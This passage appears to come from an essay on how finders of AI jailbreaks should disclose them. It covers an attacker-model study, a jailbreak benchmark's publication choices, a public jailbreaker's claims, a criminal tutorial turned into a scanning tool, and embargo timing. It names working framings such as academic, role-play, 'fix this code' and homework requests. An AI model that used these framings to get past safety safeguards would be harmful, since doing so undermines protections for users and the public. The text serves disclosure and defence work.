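*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) explains its disclosure decisions unusually clearly. Owiredu-Ashley trained one AI model to attack others and tested it on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker had up to ten turns to persuade each model to do each of five harmful tasks. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first turn.

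He withheld the attack prompts and the descriptions of two tasks because he thought exact templates could help attackers without adding much for researchers. Other researchers can ask him for the full material. But he names the kinds of framing that worked, such as presenting a request as academic work, and readers could write similar prompts in minutes. He also says he is releasing the attacker model, because he expects people to use it mainly for defence. A model that writes new jailbreaks without refusing could be more useful to an attacker than four old prompts, so the redaction probably protects very little.

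Owiredu-Ashley did not notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, because the framings were widely known and he had found "no novel technical vulnerability". That is a good reason not to keep this class of jailbreak secret, but a poor reason not to notify the companies. Anthropic surely knew that an academic framing sometimes works. It may not have known that Opus 4.6 would comply fully on the first turn with a particular request of this kind, and he could have reported that by email.

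His results are also very uncertain, as he stresses, because he held only one conversation for each task and model. If the 15 conversations were independent, four successes would be consistent with a true rate from 8% to 55%. The companies could have rerun the prompts thousands of times to measure the rate more precisely. An uncertain result is often more useful in a private report to someone who can check it than in a paper whose readers can't.

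### Judging a release by its worst realistic harm

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, planned its release more systematically. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the team sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight systems, with 24 requests in each of 11 categories, such as hate, violent crime and weapons of mass harm. The team then sent the same requests altered with known jailbreak techniques, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

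Nobody can recall published results, so Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow, not by the typical harm. For each category they considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the content has a lawful use. They also asked how skilled the likely attackers are and whether information is what those attackers lack. They decided on the following split:

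| Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|
| Each system's overall grade and loss of safety under attack | Each system's results by type of harm or attack |
| Results by type of harm, pooled across systems | Exact prompts and attack code |
| Results by attack category, pooled across systems | Which attacks were used in each category |
| Scoring rules and the automatic graders' error rates | The grading models, their instructions and thresholds |

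Pooling the results separates details that would be most useful to an attacker together. A reader can learn that role-play worked well across the eight systems and that one system did badly overall, but not that role-play got that system to help with a particular crime.

Judging by the worst harm doesn't always mean publishing less about the worst subjects. Maple and colleagues expect never to publish more than pooled results for weapons, where a lack of specialised knowledge is what keeps attackers from causing a catastrophe. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to publish each system's results in future, although no such content has a lawful use. Child-safety experts told them these figures would help organisations that respond to abuse.

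The team will wait until it can give margins of error, because results from small samples are so uncertain. If a system answers 3 of 24 requests unsafely, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%, so a second system with twice as many unsafe answers might be no worse. The automatic graders also made more mistakes than the team wanted. A wrong figure could harm a company's reputation for years, and the same risk applies when a finder ranks five chatbots after a few tries on each.

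Maple and colleagues also withheld the prompts because developers could train their systems to refuse published prompts without making the systems safer in general. The same reason applies to small findings. A finder who publishes one wording of the homework bypass should withhold a few others, because only wordings the developer hasn't seen can fairly test the fix.

Secrecy makes the results harder to check. Some other benchmarks, such as JailbreakBench, publish their attack prompts so anyone can repeat the tests. MLCommons instead gives authorised auditors and researchers controlled access, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. Review by a member is weaker evidence than an open release, but much better than asking readers to trust the team. An individual who finds a jailbreak has no such arrangement, but could ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC or an established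 researcher to hold a complete copy of the findings.

### Pliny the Liberator

The pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator usually publishes at once. SecurityWeek reported that he claimed on X to have "liberated" Anthropic's Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026. He said he had used several AI agents together to get useful information on subjects including chemistry and explosives. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety measures.

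Publishing more screenshots might not have settled this. A screenshot shows that the model answered, but readers can't tell whether the answer is accurate or whether the safeguards were meant to block it. A specialist with access to the whole conversation could have judged both without anyone posting advice about explosives.

0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* blames Pliny's post for Fable 5's suspension within days. Anthropic instead describes reviewing a report with the government and Amazon, whose researchers had found the "fix this code" bypass. The Amazon report is the better-supported explanation, though Pliny's post may have added to officials' alarm.

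In July, after Fable 5 had returned, Pliny said he would withhold a new technique for a disclosure period because he feared model bans. His claims about what the technique can do are unverified. His fear of bans was reasonable, since the government had just shown that it might respond to one jailbreak by restricting a whole product, and a ban would hurt ordinary users as well as jailbreakers.

Announcing that a technique exists but delaying the details helps only if the developer has those details and can use the time to work on a repair. Otherwise the flaw stays open and the announcement mainly encourages other people to look for it. A finder who makes such an announcement should therefore say who has received the report and when the details will be published. The threat of bans may make finders more cautious, but it could also lead some to tell nobody.

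### Whether posts lead to repairs or to copying

The evidence on both questions is thin. On repairs, the most encouraging figures come from 0DIN, which counted 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because the suspension cut the tests short. The fall suggests that Anthropic is closing off known techniques, but private reports, better training or new classifiers could explain it just as well as publicity. FAR.AI found that publicly known techniques still worked on the Google and SpaceXAI models it tested.

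Products marketed to criminals also offer a hint that jailbreak repairs work. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026) describes Luciferus, a chatbot that a seller advertised in August for $35 to $75 a month as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Researchers at the security company Sophos suspect, with low confidence, that it runs on an open-weight model from Alibaba. They point out that a jailbreak stops working once the AI company patches it, whereas this seller controls the product. If jailbreaks never expired, criminals would have less reason to pay for a substitute. But an advertisement is weak evidence of what people buy. Such services also limit what withholding a jailbreak can achieve.

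The closest thing to a documented case of copying is in Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, which reports research by the security company Cato Networks. On 31 March, a criminal who called himself Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum with six methods for getting past Claude's safeguards. Another member replied in technical detail and confirmed that the methods worked. By 21 June, Trim was advertising a tool that scans websites for vulnerabilities, with the jailbreaks built in.

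He went from a tutorial to a product in less than three months. The jailbreaks came from his own tutorial, but he built the tool mostly from other people's work, including two AI models and 14 conventional scanning programs. He also said he adapted one of its instructions from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Infosecurity Magazine does not name the leaker, so nothing connects the leak to Pliny's post. It is also unclear whether the leak improved the tool, and Anthropic publishes such prompts itself. The case shows that criminals reuse material others make public, but it does not show how much harm an ordinary post about an easy bypass does.

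Developers could use their own logs to estimate how much harm a post about a jailbreak did. They could count how often users tried the technique in the weeks before the post, in the weeks after it, and after the repair. The post did little harm if a thousand people a day were already trying the technique and the number didn't change, but a lot if the number rose from ten to five thousand. Publishing these counts for repaired jailbreaks would reveal nothing about the method.

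### What counts as fixed

An embargo should normally end with the repair, or on the shared date if several companies are involved. But a developer can repair one jailbreak while the model remains easy to break in other ways. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's documentation, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6. Some took only hours to develop. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks the Institute reported.

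If the embargo on the first of those attacks had lasted until testers stopped finding new ones, it would still have been in place when the testing programme ended. Someone who finds an easy bypass should embargo it only until the reported technique fails even when reworded.

If none of *n* independent tries succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 3/*n*. After 60 failures in a row, the rate is probably below 5%, and after 300 it is probably below 1%. Few people can send 300 forbidden requests without losing their account, so it is better for the finder to ask the developer to run the large test and share the result. The finder can then check a dozen unseen wordings.

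Many repairs will be partial, such as one that cuts the homework bypass from 12 successes in 20 tries to 2. One extension of a few weeks would be fair if the developer is working on a better repair. After that, the finder can publish the class of jailbreak and its success rates before and after the repair, while keeping the wording private. Readers then learn that the repair is incomplete, and the developer has a reason to finish it.

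### When the developer doesn't answer or won't fix it

If the developer doesn't answer, the finder can release details in stages. For the homework bypass, it would be reasonable to send a reminder after two weeks. After 30 days, the finder could publish only that the chatbot gives unsafe dieting advice and that the developer has not replied. If there is still no reply by day 45, the finder can name the class of jailbreak and give the success rates. Each step puts more pressure on the developer, who can stop the process by answering. The dates are a matter of judgement, but the finder should state them in the first report so that later releases don't look like a punishment.

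This plan would be wrong for a bypass that unlocks instructions for a weapon, because those instructions are just as dangerous when the company doesn't reply. The finder should report such a bypass to CERT/CC or a government body and tell the public, at most, that a serious report has gone unanswered.

Sometimes a developer answers that it will leave the bypass open. The Indian Express reports that companies sometimes choose this because they think weak guardrails may also enable harmless activity that counteracts the malicious kind. Its example is Claude's "pentesting" loophole, which could help defenders as well as attackers. LayerX had reported that loophole, and its chief executive, Or Eshed, predicted that a large number of attacks would eventually force AI companies to rethink.

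Once the developer has declined to fix a bypass, the usual reason for an embargo, allowing time for a repair, no longer applies. A developer that considers the bypass acceptable also has little ground to ask for secrecy. The finder can ask whether the company objects to publishing a general description. If it does, it presumably sees some danger, and the finder can ask what it intends to do about it. The article should also include the company's reason for declining, so that readers can judge the decision.

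### When the bypass is already circulating

Once attackers are sharing a bypass, keeping it secret mainly leaves defenders uninformed. Software researchers faced this situation in November 2026, when details of a serious flaw in Java, a widely used programming platform, leaked during an embargo. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Calif, the research firm withholding the details, announced on 17 November that it would publish early. Oracle and OpenJDK, which maintain Java, released fixes that afternoon, and Calif then published its analysis. People who couldn't update could switch off the vulnerable code.

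Even then, Calif held back its working exploits for specific applications. The leak had made the warning urgent, but not every attacker had a finished tool. The finder of a leaked jailbreak can likewise name its class immediately and keep the most effective wording private. That wording may have to stay private for longer, because the developer may not have a repair ready that afternoon.

The finder has to judge how widely a bypass is already circulating. If one person has described it in a chat group with twenty members, a newspaper article would spread it much further than the leak did, so the finder should send the developer a copy of the message the same day and wait before publishing. But keeping quiet about Trim's tutorial would have protected almost nobody, because he had posted it where criminals were already looking for such methods, and another member had confirmed that it worked.

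An article about a circulating bypass should still describe it in general terms and shouldn't link to the original post. If a video about the homework bypass had a million views, the finder could explain the schoolwork framing that same day, because the article would reveal less to attackers than the video already had. The article should still leave out the dieting advice itself.
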